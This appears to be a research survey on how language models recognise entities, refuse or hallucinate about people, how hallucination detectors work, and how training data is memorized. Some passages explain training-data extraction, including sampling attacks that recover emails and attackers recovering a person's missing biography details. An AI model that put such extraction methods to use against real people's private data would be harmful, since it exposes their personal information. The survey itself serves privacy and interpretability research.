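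Ferrando and colleagues had found all these directions in the base model, using autoencoders trained on its activations over ordinary text. Yet the directions changed refusals in the chat model, which Google had trained on examples that encourage it to decline. The researchers infer that chat training repurposed an existing familiarity signal. Haiku's answer of "Pickleball" outside the chat format fits this view. The small Effective Altruism Forum study *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* also fits, as it found no default refusal in the Gemma 2 base model. The base model responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar names but makes a guess for both. Its top guess for Jordan's sport was basketball, at 73%, while its top guess for Batkin's was golf, at 12%.

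### Whether models rely on these features

A push of twice the vector's length can change behaviour through parts of the network that the feature never normally affects. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) therefore repeated the Gemma 2 experiment, then limited the unknown-entity feature to values that real prompts produce. Both parts used 400 questions about unknown entities.

| Change to the unknown-entity feature | Change in refusals, percentage points |
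|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 |
| Same extreme value, at the last token of the name only | +12.0 |
| High but natural value, at the last token of the name only | +1.5 |

The margin of error for the smallest change includes zero. Che and Li also matched questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones, and the model refused the unknown ones 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from an unknown name to a known one reproduced only 12% of that gap, and the margin of error for this effect also includes zero.

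The known-entity feature did no better. Across 500 pairs of names for the same entity, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for one video game, the model's accuracy was 11 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of the gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none, so the useful information was present at the name but not in this feature.

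Familiarity may still matter as a broader signal spread over many features. Che and Li tested this with a direction computed from the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value from unknown names to known ones reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but copying it from known names to unknown ones removed only 7%. The signal was nearly enough to cause refusals, yet the model could refuse almost as often without it, perhaps because later layers compensated. In Gemma 2, the figures were 27% and 61%. Switching refusal on may therefore require a different intervention from switching it off, and the right one varies by model.

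Other attempts to control refusal through familiarity have also had mixed results. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, could separate real from invented entities perfectly in Gemma 2, using questions about places such as "Norlandia". But when they added the average difference between the two groups to the residual stream, refusals fell and the model invented more. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, studied Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and newer model, and found a feature that distinguished known from unknown entities, but steering with it did not change how well refusals matched the model's knowledge. Disabling 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to none.

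### Other languages and newer models

The familiarity signal appears in many models and languages. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) located it in the middle to upper-middle layers across languages and found that it transfers from one language to another. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes on Polish questions about Polish people and cities, then applied them to English questions with the names unchanged. The probes kept at least 96% of their accuracy, measured by AUROC. On names they had not been trained on, the probes kept at least 98% for the Polish Bielik models but between 74% and 93% for Gemma-4, a newer Google family.

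A model does not always act on the signal. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from the largest model tested in each of four families. The Bielik, PLLuM (also adapted to Polish) and Qwen3 models never refused, although probes could distinguish real from invented names in all of them. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to any signal of knowledge.

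Steering Gemma-4-12B one way along a familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it the other way lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model instead wrote fluent, made-up biographies. The pushes were at most about 40% of the vector's length, far smaller than those in the original Gemma 2 experiment, so the result is harder to dismiss as an artefact. But Brzezinka applied them at every position, tested only 42 athletes per group, and computed the direction from the same athletes, so the experiment does not establish that the model's ordinary refusals depend on this direction.

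Steering can also reduce invention on other subjects. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, derived a direction in Llama 3 8B from questions about real and invented celebrities. Steering with it made the model invent less on seven other kinds of question, including ones about proteins, laws and medical conditions, and moderate steering left most answers about real entities intact. Yang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, describes a way to build steering into training so the model hallucinates less without intervention at run time.

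*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and needs a trigger to refuse. It refused 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ends. It never refused the obscure older questions, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the recent questions it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that training after the base stage determines which behaviour is the default.

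Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal to see what it would say instead. Under the strongest steering, 77% of the former refusals became wrong answers, and hardly any became correct ones. Someone who disables a refusal to uncover a private detail might also get an invented one. However, the test is only weak evidence for this, because the refused questions concerned recent events and the model probably had no stored answers to reveal.

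### A private person with a famous name

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "When was Michael Jordan, the dentist, born?" The following prediction is inferred from the mechanism, not measured. Attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at "Jordan" cannot reflect the word "dentist", which comes later. The name should therefore activate the same known-entity features as in a question about the basketball player, and these would weaken the default refusal. The model could then give the player's birthday or invent a date, much as Haiku did with Karpathy's paper. A question about a dentist called Michael Batkin would be more likely to get "I don't know".

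Later positions in the prompt can combine the name with "dentist", which may help a capable model tell the two men apart and so reduce the risk. Putting the profession before the name would let the vector at "Jordan" reflect it too. Che and Li's results also suggest that a single known-entity feature has little influence at natural values, so the effect may be small. Researchers could measure it by asking the same questions about invented dentists, half with famous names and half with unfamiliar ones, and comparing how often the model declines to answer.

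## How recall fails and what internal signals reveal

Familiarity features can explain why a model answers a question it should have declined, but not where the wrong answer comes from. Geva and colleagues traced how early MLP layers gather associations with a name and later attention heads select one, but they studied only correct answers. Studies of wrong answers have since found that either step can fail, and that some wrong answers arise in almost the same way as right ones. This similarity limits how well hallucinations can be detected from inside a model, because a detector needs some internal difference between right and wrong answers.

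### Two steps that can fail

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests three open models with six to seven billion parameters each, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 2, using about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank factual questions. Llama 2 got about half of its questions right, and the other two each got about a quarter right. For every question, the researchers used the logit lens to decode each MLP layer's output at the last token of the subject, and recorded the highest rank that the right answer reached in any layer.

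One study classed an error as an enrichment failure if the right answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens in Llama 2), meaning that the early layers had not retrieved the fact. If the answer did reach the top 1%, the error was an extraction failure, in which the fact was available but the attention heads did not select it. Enrichment failures made up 67% of GPT-J's errors, 30% of Pythia's and 22% of Llama 2's.

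To test this division, the researchers added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens and kept the cases where the noise made the model rank the right answer above the wrong one. They then swapped the outputs of single components between the noisy and original runs. Early MLP layers had the largest effect on enrichment failures, and upper attention layers had the largest effect on extraction failures. Extraction failures were also easier to reverse. The wrong answer remained in 45% of the noise samples, compared with 86% for enrichment failures.

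In extraction failures, the subject tended to be more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, judging by the similarity of their token vectors. In enrichment failures, both associations were weak. Yu and colleagues state that models are less certain when enrichment fails, but the average entropy they report is lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76), which indicates more certainty.

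The 1% cutoff is generous. A common answer, such as the name of a large country, could be among 320 candidates even if the model hasn't stored the particular fact, so the estimated share of extraction failures may be too high. But when the diagnosis is right, the model has stored a true fact that it did not output, so a wrong answer about a person doesn't prove that their real details are absent from the model.

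The researchers also used the diagnosis to repair the models, fine-tuning each one on questions it had got wrong. The training objective strengthened the right answer in the MLP layers and weakened the wrong one in the attention layers. Llama 2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded versions of its failed questions, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also retained 95.5% of what it had previously got right, compared with 82.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

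### Wrong answers that come from recall

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in training text. A model that has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete the same sentence about her with "Portland". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one.

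Those two sentences are only illustrations. In the experiments, the researchers put 12,293 questions to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each question asked for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of a person listed in Wikidata, so every tested fact was personal.

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name, as Geva and colleagues had done. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities before blocking, $P$, with those after it, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

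$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero when blocking changes nothing, and it increases as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as a cutoff. A wrong answer above the cutoff depended on the name more than a typical correct answer does, so they counted it as associated. They counted the other wrong answers as unassociated.

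| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama 3's errors overall, but they were much more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least viewed group, 94% of Llama 3's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. In the most viewed group, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so about three in ten errors were associated.

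Inside the model, associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers. The vectors at the person's name were about the same length for both, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. The attention heads also carried about as much information from the name to the last position for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. Within each of these two groups, the last-position vectors differed greatly from one another by layer 25 of Llama 3, because each had taken on information about a particular person. The vectors for unassociated hallucinations stayed more alike because they mostly reflected the shared wording of the question.

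The researchers note that this resemblance follows partly from their method, since they used attention from the name to sort the errors. But corrupting the vectors at the name or at the last position also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers in similar ways, and these tests played no part in the sorting.

### Whether internal states show truth or recall

Cheang and colleagues then tested five ways of telling hallucinations from correct answers. Three were probes on Llama 3's internal states. The other two used only the probability of the answer and the number of page views. These are the AUROC scores for each kind of hallucination against correct answers:

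| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vector at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The answer's probability was no better than guessing at detecting associated hallucinations. Guo and Li's theorem predicts the same for errors that come from limited memory, because some false claims receive the same score as facts. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree did not solve the problem either, scoring 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated ones. Results for Mistral were similar, and its best probe scored 0.63 for associated hallucinations and 0.92 for unassociated ones.

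From this, Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether its answer is true. They contrast this with earlier work that read such signals as evidence about truth, including Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

High scores in earlier studies are compatible with this conclusion. A detector's AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its scores on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If a single detector scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, its overall score on Llama 3's errors would be

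$$0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.69 \approx 0.89$$

which looks like good detection of false answers, even though the detector would miss many errors about famous people. In practice the probes did worse than this. When the researchers trained them on both kinds of error together, their scores on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The best probe's score of 0.69 is still above chance, so Llama 3's last-token vector contains some information about whether an associated answer is right. The study covered only simple probes, short answers and two small models, so better detectors might find more. But the study does show that a high average score is not enough to establish that a model represents truth.

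The same overlap made it difficult to train Llama 3 to refuse questions that lead it to hallucinate. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned it to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It also refused 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training did not help it tell these two groups apart. When they trained it to refuse questions that had produced associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

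A strong association can also make a model attribute one person's details to another. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about Elon Ganor, a lesser-known man, in which the words "Elon" and "tech" led a model to Elon Musk.

### The search for hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate. They studied six open models from the Mistral, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. If so few neurons carry the signal for hallucination, developers could monitor them with little computation and perhaps switch them off.

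They began with trivia questions and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever declining. Another model, GPT-4o, then marked the words in each reply that stated the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". For every neuron $j$ and token $t$, the researchers calculated the size of the neuron's contribution relative to the output of its whole MLP layer:

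$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's output and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$ alone.

Using these contributions, they trained a classifier to pick out the answer words of wrong replies from everything else, including the filler in the same replies. The classifier gives each neuron a weight $\theta_j$, and training minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

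The second term, an L1 penalty, raises the loss for every non-zero weight, so training sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues used the name "H-neurons" for the neurons that kept a positive weight. These made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, depending on the model.

On new trivia questions, classifiers built on H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the H-neuron classifiers were right 66% to 76% of the time. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", they were right 97% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, where random neurons did better.

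To test whether these neurons play a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from zero to three. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the activity rose, though not always smoothly. The smallest model gave in to a doubting user more often at first and then less often.

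Gao and colleagues infer that H-neurons drive over-compliance, a general tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that invents a stranger's birthday is complying with a request for one. The idea is plausible, but the experiment measured compliance, not how often the models got facts wrong. The researchers also say that turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination.

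Without retraining, the classifiers also detected hallucinations better than chance in the base versions of the models. Chat training had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. The signal therefore seems to form during the first stage of training, as Ferrando and colleagues had found for the familiarity features in Gemma 2.

### Whether those neurons are special

An L1 penalty can make it look as though only a few neurons matter when more do. If two neurons always activate together, the classifier gains nothing by using both, so it tends to keep one and discard the other, even though the discarded neuron also predicts hallucination. A slightly different sample of questions may reverse the choice.

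Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version. Detection itself still worked. In Gemma, classifiers using four to nine of the model's 348,160 neurons scored 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

However, the selected neurons were not unique. One set of runs selected 22 neurons across the three question sets, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method left out. A correlation of 0.7 means two neurons share about half of their variation, so they are partial substitutes rather than exact copies. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets with an average overlap of only 45% to 69%. Under a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons instead of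 picking one, at most a quarter of the H-neurons ranked near the top.

Switching off the H-neurons had small effects. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when the researchers switched off random neurons in the same layers. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, compared with 50.4% with random neurons off. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but their significance tests compare the altered model with the original, not with the random control. A bigger problem is that switching the neurons off made answers slightly less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate if the neurons caused hallucination. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy.

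Two other studies found that neurons chosen at random can do almost as well. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked neurons by how differently they behaved before right and wrong answers, using only the model's state at the end of the prompt. When the classifiers used as many neurons as the residual stream has entries (several thousand), random sets scored slightly higher than the top-ranked ones in all three models tested, with 0.768 against 0.753 in Llama 3 8B. Selection did help with very small sets. On trivia questions, the top-ranked neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256, and by the most in the smallest sets.

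*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B. The best probes scored between 0.77 and 0.86, and probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer came within 0.01 of those scores. Selected neurons lost most of their advantage over random ones once probes used about 300 neurons. This is likely because many neurons carry weak, overlapping versions of the same signal, so a few hundred together can recover it.

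This redundancy would also explain why changing a few neurons does so little. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to steer the models away from hallucination using either the most predictive neurons or directions that separated correct from hallucinated answers. Across 16 combinations of model and question set, none of these interventions did significantly better than its controls, and making them stronger did not help. Some of the tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated examples and could easily have missed an effect, but the larger tests showed no significant effect either. The researchers intervened in only one layer at a time, so changing several layers together might still work.

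### Detectors trained on one subject and used on another

A hallucination detector trained on one kind of task, such as trivia, may work much less well on others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* on five open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained H-neuron classifiers on six kinds of task and tried each classifier on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others.

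Some classifiers even ranked answers backwards. In the four-billion-parameter Nemotron model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, meaning it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Classifiers transferred better between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in each direction.

Several of the six tasks, however, did not involve recalling facts. One asked the models to judge whether financial news was positive or negative, and another whether a piece of code had a security flaw. A wrong label is a different kind of mistake from an invented birthday, and unsurprisingly, different neurons predict it. Cavus and colleagues, who used only factual questions, found better transfer. Their trivia classifier scored 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on the search-engine questions, and every other transfer they tried was above chance.

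Vaddi and Vaddi also changed the activity of the H-neurons in three of the models. Switching these neurons off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The follow-up studies support the claim that small sets of neurons can predict hallucination, but they give little reason to think those neurons cause it.

### Detectors that read the question

A probe may predict whether a model will answer a question correctly without detecting whether the model has stored the fact. If a model does well on science questions and badly on history, for example, the probe could score well by recognising a question's subject. It could also use the question's format, since a model is more likely to be right when there are only two possible answers than when the question is open. Some test sets make the problem worse by listing only one of several correct answers,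 so the probe learns which kinds of question are likely to have their answers marked wrong.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured this effect in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, using a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. The encoder received the question but nothing from Llama 3 8B, the model under test. A classifier trained on the encoder's output could still predict whether Llama 3 would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 across six question sets.

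The researchers then rearranged some of the question sets so that the test covered different subjects from the training data. The table compares the small encoder with a probe on Llama 3's hidden states for two of these sets, ParaRel and Explain. Yu and colleagues took their questions from ParaRel, while Explain asks for longer answers.

| Question set | Question-only encoder | Probe inside Llama 3 |
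|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain, original | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original ParaRel questions, an encoder given only the question achieved most of the probe's success. The probe scored higher than the encoder in every case, so it did pick up something about Llama 3 itself. Seo and colleagues use the gap between the two scores to measure the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is only a rough estimate, because AUROC scores aren't additive and the encoder may miss some of the useful information in a question.

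When the researchers told Llama 3 to answer in one word, the probabilities it gave to its top candidates for the first token predicted correctness on ParaRel's new subject areas with a score of 0.73. This much simpler signal did slightly better than the probe, which used thousands of numbers. Without the one-word instruction, the signal scored 0.60.

The medical results of Vankadaru and colleagues may reflect the same shortcut. They combined four question sets of very different difficulty. Meditron, one of the medical models, hallucinated on 74% of questions from US medical licensing exams but on only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about biomedical research. Its probe scored 0.80 on the combined data. Based on the counts in the paper, ranking questions only by the error rate of the set they came from would score about 0.77. When the researchers trained and tested detectors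 on one set at a time, the detectors scored only 0.58 and 0.61 on the two sets of exam questions, but 0.85 and 0.94 on the two research sets.

Hallucination detectors can also use fame as a shortcut on questions about people. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia page views alone separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with a score of 0.87, while the best probe inside Llama 3 scored 0.93. A detector that has mainly learned that models get obscure people's birthdays wrong would flag any birthday a chatbot gives for a small-town dentist, even one the chatbot had memorized correctly.

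## When training text is memorized

A developer can check more directly whether a model has stored the dentist's birthday by testing whether it can reproduce the page where the birthday appeared. Researchers have several versions of this test, which can give different results for the same passage because they are based on different definitions of memorization.

### One listing, four measures

Suppose a model's training data includes forty copies of the same invented listing, each from a different directory website: "Dr Michael Batkin's practice is open on weekdays from nine to five. For appointments, call 555-0142."

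Researchers most often test for *discoverable memorization*. They give the model the start of a training passage, here everything up to "call", and check whether it continues with exactly the text that follows. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, and required an exact match over 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

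In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) define a passage as *extractable memorization* if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. Batkin's number would be discoverable but not extractable if only the listing's exact wording brought it out and no outsider could guess that wording. The reverse is also possible, because another prompt may work where the original wording fails. Earlier attacks had extracted far less text than tests of discoverable memorization suggested was stored. Nasr and colleagues found that this was mostly because earlier researchers could not verify which outputs were training data.

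Greedy decoding can also fail to reveal memorized text. If the model ranks the right digit second at one position in Batkin's number, greedy decoding will never produce the number. But most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so a user who asks repeatedly may still get it. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) found a real example in Pythia 12B. Under greedy decoding, the model continued a training passage correctly for 36 tokens, then chose a wrong token because the right one ranked second. With random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the full 50-token continuation.

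If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$. Hayes and colleagues call a passage $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ attempts have at least a probability $p$ of producing it once or more:

$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

At 16.2% per attempt, the chance of generating the true continuation at least once is slightly above 50% after four attempts and above 90% after 14. Researchers can calculate $p_z$ without sampling by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token of that continuation.

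Greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of 10,000 samples of Enron emails in the training data of Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited sampling could recover up to 9.04%. With few attempts, sampling recovers less than greedy decoding, so the greedy figure can overstate what an ordinary user would see. To check whether the matches were luck, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from outside the training data. Within 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of being recovered, compared with only 0.3% of the outside emails. The outside emails came from a spam-filtering collection and may have been harder to predict for other reasons, but the gap is large.

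*Counterfactual memorization* measures how much difference a passage's presence in the training data makes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it from Feldman's definition for labels:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(S,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(S,x)]$$

Here $M(S,x)$ is the share of tokens in passage $x$ that a model predicts correctly after training on the dataset $S$. The first average covers models trained with $x$, and the second covers models trained without it. Removing one copy of Batkin's listing leaves thirty-nine others, so each copy would score close to zero even if the model reproduced the number perfectly. Persuading one directory to delete the listing would therefore hardly help Batkin.

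Zhang and colleagues estimated these scores by training 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million news articles. Formulaic reports about stock options scored about 0.04, and an unusual report in capital letters about job discrimination scored 0.65. Among articles with near-duplicates, scores fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39, whereas tests based on what a model generates show the opposite trend. This method is impractical for large models because it requires so many training runs.

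### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues gave the standard early account of what increases discoverable memorization. They tested the GPT-Neo family, models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, including GPT-J, on its own training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Memorization rose log-linearly with three factors, meaning that multiplying a factor by ten added a roughly constant number of percentage points to the memorization rate.

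For model size, that number was 19 points. Repetition followed the same pattern across passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times. The largest model correctly continued 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when given 450, so testing with short prompts can make a model look safer than it is.

The researchers deliberately filled this sample with repeated text. In a separate, random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages and the smallest completed 4%. GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different data, completed 2%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases that any good model could continue. The difference between each model's rate and GPT-2 XL's is therefore better evidence of memorization than the model's rate alone.

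The pattern did not hold everywhere, even in the original paper. T5, a model that learns to fill gaps in text, memorized 3.5% of sequences that appeared 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size memorized 53.6%. T5 also memorized sequences with about 140 copies more often than some with more copies, because the 140-copy group was mainly blank space. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on a modified version of the Pile with duplicates removed, memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to removing duplicates or to the other changes in the data.

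How a model generates text may also affect how much training text it reproduces. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the probabilistic measure to diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In matched tests, diffusion models leaked substantially less personal data than left-to-right models. The diffusion models reproduced more training text when they filled in fewer tokens per step.

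### Near-duplicates and controlled training data

Studies of existing training data usually count exact copies, which understates how often the same information appears. If one directory lists "Dr. M. Batkin" and another changes the opening hours, a search for exact matches treats the listings as different texts, although both help the model learn the phone number. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 10% of the sequences with 32 exact copies in the Pile have more than 32 additional near-duplicates. This is a lower bound because the search covered only sequences that were duplicated. Some of the memorization that earlier studies attributed to exact repetition may therefore come from near-duplicates.

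Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the text themselves. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained open models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each standard model has a counterpart whose training data also contains book passages, test questions, chats and biographies. The researchers randomly chose how often each planted text appeared, from zero to 256 times, and removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts.

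With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. Memorization therefore depends on how common a text is in the whole collection, as well as on the number of copies. The larger models memorized more and needed fewer copies. The final 1-billion-parameter model did not memorize texts that the researchers planted only in the first quarter of training, but planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout.

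Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger collection and placing it early in training. Dilution is practical for a developer who is adding data anyway, although a larger model may cancel some of the benefit. Placing sensitive data early requires the developer to know which documents are sensitive, which may not be clear from a web crawl.

The planted biographies were partly synthetic, with details such as a birthday, an email address and a long identification code. An attacker who knew most of a biography could extract the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, if the training data contained 16 copies of that biography. Accuracy was much lower if the attacker knew only the name. It also varied by type of detail, so a model can memorize a person's occupation but not the email address in the same biography.

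In another version of the experiment, the researchers planted reworded biographies instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, the larger model revealed more to an attacker who knew only the person's name than it did when trained on exact copies. The rewording apparently helped it learn the facts apart from any particular sentence, so removing exact duplicates would not remove this risk.

The *Hubble* results also depend on how memorization is measured. When the training data contained four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the larger model predicted the passage measurably better, but a test for verbatim repetition showed no effect until there were 16 copies.

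### Whether one appearance is enough

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted text into the training data of Pythia models to find out how often a passage must appear in training before a model can recite it. They started from checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, and continued training each one in two ways. A control model received the original data, while a treatment model received the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. They compared the two to see what the new passages changed.

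The passages were 100 excerpts of 256 tokens each from web content newer than the Pile. The researchers also made a version of each with the tokens shuffled. To measure memorization, they prompted the model with fragments of 8 to 64 tokens and recorded the longest continuation that matched the passage exactly.

Huang and colleagues inserted a passage into the training data once and tested the model repeatedly over the next 200 training steps. With 128 examples per step, Pythia 6.9B reproduced at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. The model reproduced less when batches were larger, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. They conclude that models of this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage verbatim after seeing it once.

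Pythia 6.9B reproduces some passages that seem very rare in its training data. In a sample of the passages it had memorized, 94% appeared at least once in every five million training examples, and researchers inspected the other 6% by hand. Just over half of those followed a template, and the prompt usually already contained the details that vary. About a fifth were variants of other texts, with differences such as spacing or punctuation. The rest continued an obvious pattern or combined common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model saw the passage in training could already produce it.

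Text that appears only once in the training data can still affect a model. In *Hubble*, some models answered certain test questions more accurately after training on a single planted copy of the relevant text. Similarly, a model could become slightly more likely to produce a birthday that appears once in an obituary, even if it can't recite the obituary. Both studies used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models generally need less repetition to memorize text.

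Better models also memorize more. Huang and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints from 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps into training and found that later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of text after the same number of repetitions. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized more from 20 repetitions than the 160-million-parameter model did from 40. Later checkpoints were better at memorizing even shuffled text, although all but one checkpoint found ordinary text easier to memorize.

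### Reciting by reconstruction

Ordinary text may be easier to memorize because a model doesn't need to store every word of it. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the residual-stream vector at one prompt token with a vector from unrelated text, then checking whether the model still produced the next memorized token. They repeated this for every prompt token and layer. Many recited tokens, especially later ones, did not depend on any single vector in the prompt. Some followed from the grammar of the recited text, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one.

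The researchers then copied internal vectors from a treatment model into its control, which had never seen the inserted passages. With these vectors, the control could produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control's own attention or MLP weights processed the copied input. The control predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly without the copied vectors.

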